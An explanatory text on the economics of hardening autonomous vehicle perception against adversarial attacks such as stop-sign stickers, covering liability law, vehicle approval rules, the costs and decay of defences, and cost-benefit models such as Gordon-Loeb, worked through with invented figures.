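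To see how this changes the decision, suppose the operator leaves suspensions and lost customers out of its estimate, so each successful attack costs it $50,000. Suppose also that one success in 100 kills somebody, an average loss of $142,000 per success at the department's value, and that four in 100 cause other injuries worth $700,000 each, or $28,000 per success. Injuries and deaths then cost $170,000 per success, of which the operator pays $20,000. With the operator's other $30,000 in costs, society loses $200,000 per success. The costs and effects of the measures in the next table are also invented.

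| Option | Yearly cost of the measure | Successes left per year | Total for the operator | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the risk | $0 | 4 | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Harden | $60,000 | 2 | $160,000 | $460,000 |
| Redesign | $250,000 | 0.5 | $275,000 | $350,000 |

Hardening is the cheapest option for the operator, even though redesign is cheapest for society as a whole. Each year, redesign would cost the operator $190,000 more than hardening and reduce its own losses by only $75,000, but it would reduce everyone's combined losses by $300,000.

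If the operator adds back the cost of suspensions and lost customers, each successful attack costs it $180,000. Hardening then costs $420,000 a year and redesign $340,000, so the operator also prefers redesign. The threat of losing its permit makes the operator act as if it had to pay for much more of the harm to others.

### Liability in the United States

Liability law moves some of the cost back to the manufacturer. In many US states, a person claiming that a product's design was defective must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, uses this test. Courts weigh the alternative's cost and any loss of usefulness against the harm it would have prevented. Some states also, or instead, consider whether the product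 was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

The comparison is close to the one in the table. A lawyer for an injured driver could argue that a map of stop signs would have cost $190,000 a year more than retraining the detector and prevented $300,000 more harm. The operator's savings don't matter here, because the test is based on harm to the victims. The operator's own estimate could become evidence if it shows that the operator knew which option was cheaper for society and rejected it.

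This test applies to makers and sellers. A delivery company that buys its vehicles is more likely to face a negligence claim, for example because it kept using vehicles it knew were vulnerable.

It is less clear how courts would treat harm that an attacker deliberately caused. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) noted that software vendors had generally not been liable for attacks on their products, and that courts had no industry standard for judging a company's defenses against adversarial examples. It also said that when a product is built from open-source and commercial parts, it is hard to establish which component failed. In the eight years since, researchers have published many more attacks on traffic signs, so a maker would find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen one.

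The attacker is also liable, at least in theory. The paper suggests that putting stickers on a stop sign might violate the main US anti-hacking law, because the stickers arguably transmit code that damages a computer. But the police first have to find the attacker, who may be unable to pay for a serious injury.

### The EU's new liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) is more explicit about software and attacks. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so it does not yet apply to any vehicle. The 1985 directive it replaces continues to cover older products, which would include the delivery operator's existing fleet if it were in Europe.

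Under the new rules, software is a product, and courts must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements when they decide whether a product is defective. An injured person does not have to prove negligence. A maker is normally not liable for a defect that probably arose after the sale, unless the defect comes from software under its control or from a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. A company that can update its vehicles remotely therefore remains responsible for their detectors for years.

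If a defect and an attack together cause the damage, the attacker's role does not reduce the maker's liability to the victim. The victim still has to prove the defect, and a successful attack is not enough to prove one. However, a court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely.

The maker has a defence if scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under the maker's control, although member states may remove this defence for some products. Eykholt and colleagues published their sticker attack in 2017, so the defence looks weak for a detector that similar stickers can fool. It might still hold if the attack were of a new kind.

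Two limits of the directive affect a loss estimate. It covers death, injury and damage to private property, but not property used only for professional purposes, so another company could not use it to claim for a damaged delivery van. It also does not treat a product as defective just because a better one exists. An injured person who points to a competitor's map would have to explain why the vehicle without a map lacked the safety people are entitled to expect.

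A retrofit can also change who is liable. An operator that substantially modifies a vehicle outside the original maker's control, and then puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. A modification can be substantial if it creates a hazard the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee. Stopping by map makes the vehicle depend on accurate positioning, which could create such a hazard, so the operator should find out before starting the retrofit whether it would take on the maker's liability. Having the maker carry out or authorise the change may avoid this.

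### Vehicle approval and the engineering standard

In some markets, makers of road vehicles also have to address cybersecurity before they can sell a vehicle. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires them to carry out an exhaustive risk assessment for each vehicle type, apply "proportionate mitigations" to the risks they identify, and test whether those mitigations work. Authorities must refuse approval if any of these is missing. Makers also have to monitor attacks on vehicles already in use and report at least once a year on whether their defences still work, so part of the upkeep of a defence is compulsory. In the EU, the regulation has covered new vehicle types since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States does not use this approval system.

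The regulation does not determine how much a maker should spend on defending against altered signs. Its list of threats includes interference with sensors, and makers must also consider any other relevant risk. But it defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and a sticker on a sign does not touch them. A maker could dispute whether the regulation covers such a sticker, but leaving a well-known attack out of an "exhaustive" assessment would be hard to defend.

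According to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, only vehicle manufacturers, not operators, can get this approval, and they must pass security requirements on to their suppliers. An operator that buys its vehicles can ask the manufacturer whether the risk assessment included altered signs and what the tests showed.

ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, describes how to do such an assessment. UNECE mentions it only in a footnote, as an example of what approval staff should know, so the regulation does not make it compulsory. Engineers rate the impact of an attack on safety, finances, operation and privacy from negligible to severe. They also rate its feasibility from very low to high, for example by the time, expertise, equipment, knowledge and access that an attacker would need. They combine the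 ratings into a risk value and choose one of four treatments:

- Avoiding the risk means removing its source, for instance by withdrawing the function or by redesigning the vehicle so that no decision depends on reading the sign.
- Reducing it includes hardening, and redesigns that leave some of the risk in place.
- Sharing it means passing part of the cost to somebody else through insurance or contracts.
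- Retaining it means accepting it.

Feasibility ratings, like Chakraborty and Chen's scores, cannot replace the number of encounters in a loss estimate. *Navigating Security and Safety Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Rahim, Ali and Barabady, 2025) uses a similar method and rates adversarial attacks on cameras as high in likelihood and critical in impact, which calls for "immediate action", but it gives no yearly rate or cost. It gives the same priority to a fallen tree on a motorway, which it rates as low in likelihood.

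The EU AI Act deals with adversarial attacks more directly than the vehicle regulation does. Its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient to attacks and, where appropriate, to have measures against inputs designed to make a model err. The article does not apply directly to cars, vans and lorries covered by EU vehicle approval law, though the European Commission has to take its requirements into account when writing new vehicle rules. It does apply to other perception systems on the Act's high-risk list, such as systems that identify people at a distance by their faces. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems on that list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

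## What hardening costs and how long it lasts

Engineers can harden a perception system by retraining the model, cleaning the image before it reaches the model, or checking the model's output. Any of these methods may require computing for training, add delay or extra hardware on the vehicle, reduce accuracy on ordinary images, and take staff time to build and test. The operator pays for training once per version of the model, however many vehicles run it, but pays for extra hardware on every vehicle.

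### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means retraining a model on attacked images, which engineers produce by attacking the model as it learns. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made this the standard approach by treating it as one optimisation inside another:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum, over all changes δ no larger than ε, of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

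Here θ is the model's internal settings, x an image, y its correct label and L a measure of the model's error. The inner part searches for the most damaging change δ within the limit ε, and the outer part adjusts the model to reduce the error on the changed image.

If the inner search takes ten steps per image, and each step takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, adversarial training needs about eleven times the usual computing. The 2017 paper also found that a network needs to be much larger to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images. Chen and colleagues count no run-time overhead for adversarial training, which is right as long as the network stays the same size. If it has to grow, every vehicle has to run the larger model.

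The limit ε usually allows a tiny change to every pixel in the image. A sticker does the opposite, making a large change to a small area, so a good score against small digital changes is not evidence of protection against stickers. Chen and colleagues' tests on stop signs show how far the two can differ. They retrained a detector on a few hundred attacked images, tried other defences on the original detector, and measured the share of signs found:

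| Defence | Random noise | FGSM | Auto-PGD | RP2 stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1% | 61.0% | 89.3% | 83.8% |
| Training on a mixture of all four attacks | 96.7% | 95.2% | 97.6% | 89.0% |
| Training on RP2 only | 54.5% | 60.4% | 87.6% | not tested |
| Median filter | 89.9% | 75.0% | 94.8% | 83.6% |
| Diffusion cleaning | 98.0% | 94.0% | 99.3% | 90.0% |

FGSM and Auto-PGD use the model's internal settings to calculate small changes across the image. Training on the mixture worked very well against them and against noise. Against stickers, which the team added digitally, it reduced the share of missed signs only from 16% to 11%. With stickers, an overall detection score that also accounts for false detections fell from 89% to 82% after the training.

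Training on stickers alone made the detector worse at finding signs in noisy images. Cameras produce similar noise at night and in fog or rain, so a detector hardened only against stickers might miss more signs in those conditions. Chen and colleagues also seem to have tested the retrained detectors on images they had attacked beforehand, and an attacker who adapted to the retrained detectors would probably fool them more often.

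More recently, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* that training on a mixture of strong attacks with different aims, such as disturbing an object's position and changing its label, made detectors more robust than training on any single attack. Their benchmark covers only digital attacks without patches, so an operator can use it to choose training data but not to predict how robust a detector will be to stickers.

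Winter and colleagues also found that current attacks carry over poorly to detectors built on transformers, a newer type of neural network. An operator that is about to replace its detector anyway might gain some protection at little extra cost by choosing a transformer-based one. The advantage may not last, because attackers can start designing attacks for transformers too.

### The cost of missing clean signs

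A small loss of clean accuracy can outweigh the benefit of hardening. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of the 5,000 delivery vehicles passes 20 stop signs a day on 300 days a year. The fleet then makes 30 million approaches a year, of which only 60 are to altered signs. If hardening halves the number of successful attacks from four to two but makes the detector miss one more clean sign in every million approaches, it prevents two missed signs a year and causes 30.

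Few operators could afford a test that would reveal such a small change. As a precaution, they can keep the old detector running beside the new one and have the vehicle stop if either detects a stop sign. This roughly doubles the computing needed for detection. It also makes appearing attacks easier, since the attacker needs to fool only one of the two models.

Chen and colleagues report results for their retrained stop-sign detectors only on attacked images, so they don't estimate this loss. They found a possible side effect in a different model, which estimates the distance to the car ahead in OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system. Under the strongest attack, retraining on the mixture cut the average error within 20 metres from 34 metres to 6. But for cars 60 to 80 metres away, in images with random noise, it shifted the average error from almost zero to −43 metres. A negative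 error means the model places the car too close, which could cause needless braking. This measurement should be repeated before anyone relies on it, because the errors at that distance were below 1.5 metres under the other three attacks.

### Cleaning the image

Image cleaning is meant to remove an attack before the model processes the image. A median filter, for example, replaces each pixel with the middle value of the pixels around it, which removes isolated specks. Filters like this need no training and are easy to add. Chen and colleagues measured an average filtering time of about 20 milliseconds per image. A camera that records 30 frames a second delivers one every 33 milliseconds, so a filter that shares a processor with the detector would use about 60% of the available time.

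The median filter did nothing against stickers. Two other filters, one that reduced the number of colour levels and one that randomly resized or shifted the image, did no better. This is unsurprising, since a sticker is much larger than the group of pixels a filter usually considers at once. Random noise alone had hardly affected the distance model, but applying the random filter to noisy images made the model underestimate the distance to faraway cars by 24 metres on average.

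Diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators, can do more because they redraw the image. With diffusion cleaning, the detector found 90% of the signs with stickers. But cleaning took one to two seconds per image, and a vehicle at 25 mph travels 11 to 22 metres in that time. If the vehicle can first detect a stop sign from 30 metres away, that is a large part of the distance it has left to brake. Keeping up with 30 frames a second would also take 30 to 60 processors working in parallel, and each result would still arrive one to two seconds late.

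In *PhySense*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) got much worse results from a different diffusion cleaner, DiffPure. It changed the detector's answer for 98% of attacked images, but the new answer was right only about a quarter of the time. Some of the redrawn vehicles had extra wheels. Yu and colleagues attribute this to image size, since DiffPure was trained on images 256 pixels square and their detector used 416-pixel images. An operator may therefore have to pay to train a cleaner for its own cameras, on top of the already high cost of running it.

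### Patch defences and their guarantees

Some defences search for the patch itself. Jujutsu, which Yu and colleagues also tested, finds the part of the image that most influences the model and pastes it into other images. If the model gives those images the same label as the original, Jujutsu treats the pasted part as a patch and fills in that area of the original. Its designers intended it for patches that make any object look like the same thing. Against the patches Yu and colleagues used, which were made for particular objects, Jujutsu missed 80% of the attacks and restored the correct label in only 11% of cases. The areas it marked often covered only part of the patch.

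A certified defence depends less on guessing what the patch will look like, because it comes with a mathematical proof that no patch up to a stated size can change the model's output for a given image.

One way to get such a guarantee is by voting. The model classifies the image many times, each time seeing only a narrow vertical strip, and the label with the most votes wins. A patch can affect only the strips it overlaps. If a strip s pixels wide starts at every column of the image, a patch p pixels wide overlaps at most p + s − 1 strips. In the worst case, each of these takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up, so the answer cannot change as long as

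winner's votes − runner-up's votes > 2 × (p + s − 1).

An image 200 pixels wide has 200 strips if strips that run past the right edge continue from the left. With strips 20 pixels wide and patches up to 30 pixels wide, a patch can affect at most 49 votes, so the answer is certified if the winner leads by more than 98. If "stop sign" gets 150 votes and "speed limit" gets 40, the lead is 110 and the answer is certified. If the votes are 130 and 50, the lead is 80 and the answer is not certified, although an attacker might still fail to change it.

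The proof covers every possible pattern, so changing the pattern cannot defeat it. An attacker can still get around the guarantee with a larger sticker, a second sticker elsewhere on the sign, or infrared light shone across the whole sign. A certified answer can also be wrong, so a useful test result is the share of images that the model both gets right and can certify, for a patch size that attackers could plausibly use.

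Voting also takes a lot of computation. The model may have to run 200 times per image, though on less of the image each time, and it will probably misclassify more clean images because no run covers a whole sign. This version protects only a classifier, so an attacker can instead target the detector that finds the sign first.

### Checking the output while driving

Yu and colleagues' defence, PhySense, leaves the detector unchanged and checks whether the detector's labels make sense. It estimates an object's size, surface texture, movement and interactions with nearby objects. It combines these estimates with its results from earlier frames to infer the most likely label, then compares that label with the detector's. If the detector reports a pedestrian but the object is as big as a van and moves like one, PhySense raises an alarm and suggests a different label.

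In tests on two public driving datasets and one simulated one, PhySense caught more than 99% of the misclassifications and suggested the right label for at least 98%. It averaged 37 milliseconds per input on a server with a high-end graphics card. In a driving simulation, this delay moved the car less than 3 centimetres from its path on average. Most of the computing time goes into analysing texture, so an operator with cheaper hardware could sample one area of each object instead of eight. In Yu and colleagues' tests, that reduced the share of correct labels from 98.3% to 95.2%.

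These results don't cover attacks on stop signs, the delivery operator's main problem. The tests used only cars, trucks, buses, bicycles and pedestrians that the detector had found but mislabelled. If stickers make the detector miss a stop sign altogether, there is no label to check. Signs also don't move, and when Yu and colleagues removed movement from the evidence, the share of correct labels fell to 83%.

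False alarms would take up staff time. In two of the three datasets, PhySense disagreed with about 5% of correct labels. If a vehicle passes 1,000 other road users a day, that is 50 false alarms per vehicle per day, while the whole fleet meets only 60 altered signs a year. Yu and colleagues found that most of the errors confused cars with trucks, which often call for the same driving response. But the vehicle cannot stop for every alarm, so engineers would still have to decide which ones it can ignore and test those rules. PercepGuard, an older check that uses only the movement of the detector's boxes, had a false alarm rate of 23%.

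### What attackers and defenders spend

Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis that includes papers written with colleagues, compares the cost of attacking a model with the cost of training it. The comparison uses a measure called TRASH, short for "training rate and survival heuristic":

TRASH = training time per image ÷ expected time for an attack to succeed

To estimate the expected time, Meyers and colleagues attacked many versions of a model and recorded how long the attacks took and how often they worked. They then applied survival analysis, which researchers also use to study how long patients live or machine parts last. A score far above 1 means the model is "broken", because attacking it costs less than improving it.

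A defender with a score below 1 can still spend far more time than an attacker, because the formula counts training time for a single image. A model has to learn from all its training images, while an attacker may need only one success. With 48,000 training images and a score of 1, the defender's total training time is 48,000 times the attacker's expected time for one success. The results are also unclear, because one paper in the thesis states in its discussion of limitations that every network tested met the minimum requirement, but in its conclusion that every one failed.

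The same paper gives a clearer result on network size. Networks with up to 152 layers withstood attacks a little longer than one with 18, but mostly because they took longer to process each image, which slows an attacker who has to run the model repeatedly. Training time rose much faster than this benefit. The extra delay does little against stickers, because the attacker finishes the calculations before placing them.

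This doesn't contradict the 2017 finding that robust models need larger networks, because Meyers and colleagues compared added noise, confidence thresholds and reduced image precision, but not adversarial training. Together, the results suggest that an operator should pay for a larger network only if adversarial training needs one.

Expensive training hardware may not be necessary either. Meyers and colleagues also compared three graphics processors that rented for $0.81, $1.60 and $2.55 an hour in December 2023. The choice of processor made little difference to accuracy, with or without attacks. The researchers planned 9,000 trials, 1,000 for each combination of processor and dataset, on a total budget of $1,000, or about 11 cents per trial. The images were at most 32 pixels square, so training a detector for road scenes would cost far more.

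The TRASH score leaves out much of the burden on a physical attacker, such as the cost of printing a sticker, the time needed to put it up and the risk of arrest. It is more useful for rejecting weak models before the operator pays to test them on a track, which is the use Meyers proposes.

### Safety standards that hardened models still miss

Meyers and colleagues also compared the failure rates of image classifiers, with and without defences, with the rates that industrial safety standards allow. The thesis gives the maximum allowed rate as between one in a trillion and one in a thousand trillion, depending on how many lives are at risk. The classifiers failed far more often than that. Showing by ordinary testing that a model meets the standard would take more than a trillion images, or about a thousand years of video at 30 frames a second.

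Part of the gap would exist without attacks, because a classifier that gets 99.9% of clean images right still makes one mistake in a thousand. The experiments also used small images and constant digital attacks, whereas a vehicle on the road rarely meets an attack and sees each sign in many frames. The finding is a good reason not to rely on an image classifier alone where a single error could kill somebody, but hardening may still reduce an operator's losses.

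### A yearly budget

The earlier comparison of options put hardening at an invented $60,000 a year for the delivery operator. If the operator uses adversarial training and retrains the detector once a year, the money might go on the following:

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Computing for training | $5,000 |
| Extra hardware in the vehicles | $0 |
| Checking for lost accuracy on clean signs | $15,000 |
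| Engineers' time for preparing attacks and retraining | $25,000 |
| Track tests, including adaptive attacks | $15,000 |
| Total | $60,000 |

Computing is less than a tenth of this budget, so an operator that counts only the training run would badly underestimate the total cost. A run-time check would have a different budget. If it needs a $500 computer in each of the 5,000 vehicles, the hardware costs $2.5 million, or $500,000 a year over five years, before installation and testing.

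### How protection wears off

Defences lose value partly because attackers learn about them. Yu and colleagues tested PhySense against attackers who knew how it worked. In ordinary tests, it had missed at most 0.35% of misclassifications. With the most successful adaptive method, 12% of attacks got past it on at least one object. The two figures measure slightly different things, and the adaptive attacks rarely worked in physical tests, so PhySense still offered real protection. But Yu and colleagues expect that an attacker with more time and computing power could exceed 12%.

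An operator that accepts a test without adaptive attacks can therefore be far too optimistic. Based on ordinary tests, it would expect fewer than four in 1,000 misclassifications to get past PhySense, but 120 or more might if attackers have studied the defence. Before buying a defence, an operator should ask whether the testers knew how it worked, how long they had to attack it, and whether they attacked the complete system or only the original model.

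Updates can also undo earlier hardening. Engineers retrain detectors to recognise new signs or work with new cameras, and if they leave attacked images out of the training data, the new version may lose its protection. Retraining against a single new attack can do harm too, as it did when Chen and colleagues trained a detector only on stickers. Engineers therefore have to keep old attacks in the training data and repeat the old tests with every release.

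This makes upkeep more expensive over time. If the operator starts with six attacks in its track tests and adds two a year, it will be testing 14 in the fifth year. At the same cost per attack, the annual cost of track tests will have risen from $15,000 to $35,000.

Some new attacks differ from any the operator has tested. A detector hardened against printed stickers in 2025 was probably never exposed to the cheap infrared attack published in 2026. The hardening may help against it by chance, but the operator cannot know without a new test.

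A common mistake is to budget for a defence as if it were a single purchase. Suppose a defence prevents b successful attacks in its first year and, without upkeep, keeps a fraction r of its effect from each year to the next. Over n years it prevents

b × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

successful attacks. If the delivery operator pays for one round of retraining that prevents two successful attacks a year, and assumes that the effect is permanent, it expects to prevent ten in five years. If the defence loses half its effect each year, it will prevent fewer than four. At $180,000 per successful attack, the operator's losses would be about $1.1 million higher than it had planned for.

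The operator can estimate r by testing again after a year, using the attacks available by then, and comparing how many the defence stops with the earlier result. The first retest is worth paying for even if no attack has succeeded during that year, because the absence of successful attacks is only weak evidence that the defence still works.

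## How much hardening is worth buying

An operator should keep spending on hardening as long as each extra dollar avoids at least a dollar of expected loss. Economists call this comparing marginal cost with marginal benefit. The rule applies to the next purchase rather than the whole budget, because a budget can avoid more loss than it costs overall even when the next purchase would not.

The delivery operator expects four successful attacks a year at $180,000 each, or $720,000. Suppose it can buy up to three rounds of hardening, with these invented effects:

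| Round | Extra cost per year | Successes left per year | Loss avoided by this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60,000 | 2 | $360,000 |
| 2 | $60,000 | 1.4 | $108,000 |
| 3 | $60,000 | 1.1 | $54,000 |

The operator should stop after the second round, because the third costs $6,000 more than it saves, even though the three rounds together cost $180,000 and save $522,000.

The table leaves out any clean accuracy that the hardened model loses, which matters more the rarer attacks are.

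### The share of attacked inputs at which hardening wins

Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, compare an ordinary model with a hardened one. If attackers alter a share ρ of the inputs, the share that a model gets right is

(1 − ρ) × clean accuracy + ρ × robust accuracy.

Hardening lowers the clean accuracy by some amount Δacc and raises the robust accuracy by Δrob. The operator loses Δacc on the unattacked inputs and gains Δrob on the attacked ones, so the hardened model gets more inputs right when ρ × Δrob is larger than (1 − ρ) × Δacc. Rearranging gives the threshold:

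ρ > Δacc ÷ (Δacc + Δrob).

Samsinger and colleagues applied this to the results in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the 2017 paper on adversarial training. The paper's larger network sorted small photographs into ten classes. With ordinary training it got 95.2% of clean images and 3.5% of attacked images right, and with adversarial training 87.3% and 45.8%. Adversarial training therefore lost 7.9 points on clean images and gained 42.3 on attacked ones, which puts the threshold at about 16%, though Samsinger and colleagues give it as roughly 17%. When the share of images attacked is below the threshold, the undefended model makes fewer mistakes overall.

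Those accuracies are nine years old and should be treated as historical. An operator needs the figures for its own detector, which can give a very different threshold. For a faster training method from 2019, Samsinger and colleagues found that the undefended model was best when less than about 10% of inputs were attacked, a light setting of the defence was best between 10% and 30%, and a heavier setting was best above 30%. Two other settings were not the best choice at any attack rate.

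A delivery fleet will not find stickers on a tenth of its stop signs. Samsinger and colleagues think the realistic share of inputs an attacker can alter may be as low as 1%, and the delivery operator's hypothetical 60 encounters in 30 million approaches are far below that. By this formula, almost nobody should harden anything, but the formula applies only if every error is equally expensive and both models cost the same to build, and neither is generally true.

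### Attackers who count their costs

Samsinger and colleagues also model the attacker as somebody who attacks only when it pays. If an attempt costs O, a success is worth R₊ and a failure brings a penalty R₋, attacking pays when

success rate > (O + R₋) ÷ (R₊ + R₋).

They argue that the right-hand side is usually close to zero, because few people are punished for a failed attack on a model. A rational attacker would then attack at every opportunity. That seems right for someone sending altered images to a website, but less so for someone climbing a ladder to put up stickers. Suppose a success is worth $1,000 to an attacker, an attempt costs $50, and a failed attempt costs another $200 on average in fines and trouble. The attack is worth attempting only if its chance of success exceeds 250 ÷ 1,200, or about 21%. This attacker would go ahead at the laboratory success rate of 51.6%, but not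 at the 6.67% that Wang and colleagues measured on commercial cars.

Hardening that pushes the success rate below the level at which an attacker would bother trying prevents attempts as well as successes, so an estimate that holds the number of encounters fixed will undervalue it. The value of this deterrence is hard to estimate because attackers have to know that their chances have fallen, and some, such as a person protesting against delivery robots, may not care about the odds.

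Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues (2024), in *On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, extended the game to any number of attacks and defences and based its values on measurements. They tested three network architectures, two training methods and four attacks in several variants, collecting 300 data points on accuracy, robustness and computing costs. Some cheap attacks that researchers had dismissed as irrelevant turned out to be sensible choices for the attacker. These include a single pattern that works on many different images, and an attack prepared on a different model with only a few steps of optimisation. An operator that tests only the strongest attack it can find may therefore overlook a weaker one that many more people can afford.

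Merkle and colleagues conclude that it is rational for defenders to hide as much as possible about their systems. The evidence on how much this helps is mixed. Secrecy barely protected the small classifier that Zhang and colleagues attacked digitally, but attacks prepared without knowledge of the target mostly failed on commercial cars. Keeping the model's design confidential costs little, so under the marginal rule it should be among the first measures funded. It does not stop someone who rents or steals a vehicle from testing stickers against its perception system.

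### Putting a price on each kind of error

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, add the missing prices. Their model uses six quantities:

- A is the accuracy of the ordinary model on unattacked inputs.
- z is the accuracy that the robust model gives up.
- p is the share of all inputs that attackers have altered.
- cₙ is the cost of an ordinary error.
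- cₐ is the cost of an error on an attacked input.
- D is the extra cost of making the model robust.

They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model gets attacked inputs wrong only as often as clean ones. Both assumptions favour the robust model. The expected cost per input is then

ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z) + D.

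Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the robust model is cheaper when

cₐp(A − z) > cₙ(1 − p)z + D.

The left side is the attack losses the robust model avoids. The right side is the cost of its extra ordinary errors plus D, the cost of making it. Every other term is a cost per input, so D must be too. For the delivery operator, $60,000 a year spread over 30 million approaches is a fifth of a cent each.

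The formula as printed in the paper has two misprints that need correcting before use. The third equation, which includes D, has a minus sign before the robust model's losses from attacks, where the first equation has a plus. With the minus sign, errors on attacked inputs would earn the operator money. The second equation is missing a z after cₙ. The mistakes seem to be typographical rather than errors in reasoning, because the paper's final result for equal error costs, cₙ = D ÷ (Ap − z), follows from the version with the plus sign.

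If both kinds of error cost the same and D is zero, the condition simplifies to z < Ap. In Raff and colleagues' example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacked. The robust model can lose at most 0.95 × 1%, or 0.95 percentage points, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. The hardened network of 2017 would fail this test because it lost 7.9 points, about eight times the limit.

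In Raff and colleagues' formula, for a fixed z, the saving from a robust model grows with the ordinary model's accuracy, A, because a more accurate model has more correct answers for an attacker to spoil. They also write that a robust model helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate, which contradicts the formula.

### When attacked errors cost more

The result changes completely once attacked errors are more expensive. Take A = 0.95, z = 0.01 and D = 0, and let an attacked error cost 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one. The condition becomes

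1,000 × p × 0.94 > (1 − p) × 0.01,

and the threshold for p is about one input in 94,000. With equal costs it would have been about one in 95.

Whether a ratio of 1,000 is realistic depends on the system. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan that a model approves by mistake. An ordinary borrower may return the money, or a court can recover it, whereas a fraudster has already moved it abroad. When a vehicle misses a stop sign, however, the likely damage is similar whether the cause is glare or stickers. An attack could plausibly do somewhat more damage, because the attacker can choose a busy junction and the same stickers can catch several vehicles. At a ratio of 10, the threshold is about one input in 940.

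Face recognition at a secure door might justify a much higher ratio. When the system fails to recognise an employee, the employee tries again, but when it mistakes an attacker for an employee, the attacker gets into the building.

### Counting encounters instead of frames

All of these formulas use the share of inputs that are attacked, so their results depend heavily on what the operator counts as an input. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 864,000 frames in an eight-hour day, and the 5,000 delivery vehicles record about 1.3 trillion frames a year. If each of the 60 encounters lasts 80 frames, 4,800 frames show an altered sign, or one in 270 million. If the operator instead counts approaches to stop signs, the share is 60 in 30 million, or one in 500,000, which is 540 times higher.

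The costs must also be for the same unit as the error rate. The sensible unit is one decision by the vehicle, which for a stop sign means a whole approach. A single bad frame usually does no harm, but missing the sign throughout an approach can cause a crash. An operator that multiplies a per-frame error rate by the cost of a crash will get a huge figure for ordinary errors and conclude that no hardening could ever be worth buying.

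Accuracy also needs to be measured for each approach to a sign. A loss of one percentage point is unremarkable in a test on single images, but if the detector missed one more sign in every 100 approaches, the fleet would miss 300,000 more signs a year.

The operator can drop the assumption that every attack succeeds and use its own yearly figures:

successes prevented × cost of a success > extra clean signs missed × cost of a missed sign + yearly cost of hardening.

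The first round of hardening costs $60,000 and prevents two successful attacks a year, worth $360,000. That leaves $300,000 to cover any extra errors the hardening causes on clean signs. If each of those errors also costs $180,000, the operator breaks even at 1.7 extra errors a year, or one in 18 million approaches. Confirming by driving, at 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher would take about 54 million approaches without an extra error, or almost two years of driving by the whole fleet.

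Nobody can run that test before release, which strengthens the case for keeping the old detector running alongside the new one. Running both will cause some unnecessary stops, but these are less serious than missed signs, and the operator can count them within weeks.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

The formulas so far compare one hardened model with one ordinary model. An operator that can choose how much to spend needs to know how its losses fall as spending rises. The best-known treatment comes from computer security, in Gordon and Loeb (2002), *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. They consider a set of information, such as a customer database, with a probability v that somebody breaches it and a loss L if that happens. Without further spending, the expected loss is vL. Spending an amount x lowers the probability to S(x, v), which they call the security breach function, and the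 firm should choose x to make

S(x, v) × L + x

as small as possible. The minimum lies where one more dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar, which is the marginal rule again.

Gordon and Loeb assume that spending has diminishing returns, and that it can bring the risk close to zero but never all the way. They study two families of breach function:

S = v ÷ (1 + αx)^β

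S = v^(1 + αx)

α and β describe how effectively spending reduces risk. In the first family, each extra dollar removes a smaller proportion of the remaining risk than the last, while in the second, every dollar removes the same proportion.

Suppose an operator expects to lose $2 million a year, and spending $x million on hardening reduces this to $2 ÷ (1 + 2x) million. The next dollar spent then reduces the loss by 4 ÷ (1 + 2x)² dollars. The operator should keep spending until this reduction falls to $1, which happens when 1 + 2x = 2, or x = 0.5. Spending $0.5 million cuts its expected loss to $1 million and its total cost to $1.5 million.

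That is 25% of the original expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that for both of their families the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%, where e is about 2.718. To see why for the second family, suppose that spending x reduces the expected loss from E to E × e^(−kx). The best x is then ln(kE) ÷ k, which as a share of the expected loss is ln(kE) ÷ kE. This ratio is never more than 1/e, and it reaches 1/e only when kE = e.

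### A ceiling and not a target

The best amount to spend can be well below the ceiling, which is sometimes mistaken for a recommended budget. In the example, the ceiling is about 37% of $2 million, or $736,000. Spending that much would reduce the operator's expected loss to $809,000, for a total cost of $1,545,000, which is $45,000 more than at the best amount. If hardening worked less well and reduced the loss to 2 ÷ (1 + 0.4x), even the first dollar would save only 80 cents, so the operator should spend nothing, although the ceiling would still be $736,000.

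The size of the expected loss is also a poor guide to spending. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a later introduction to the model, uses the example of an invented manufacturer that decides how much to spend on protecting each of 20 sets of information, in steps of $1 million. One set is worth $100 million and has an 80% chance of a breach. The first $1 million cuts its expected loss from $80 million to $10 million, and further spending stops being worthwhile after $3 million. Another set is also worth $100 million but has only a 20% chance of a breach, so its expected loss is $20 million. Spending reduces that loss more slowly and remains worthwhile up to $4 million, which is $1 million more than for the first set.

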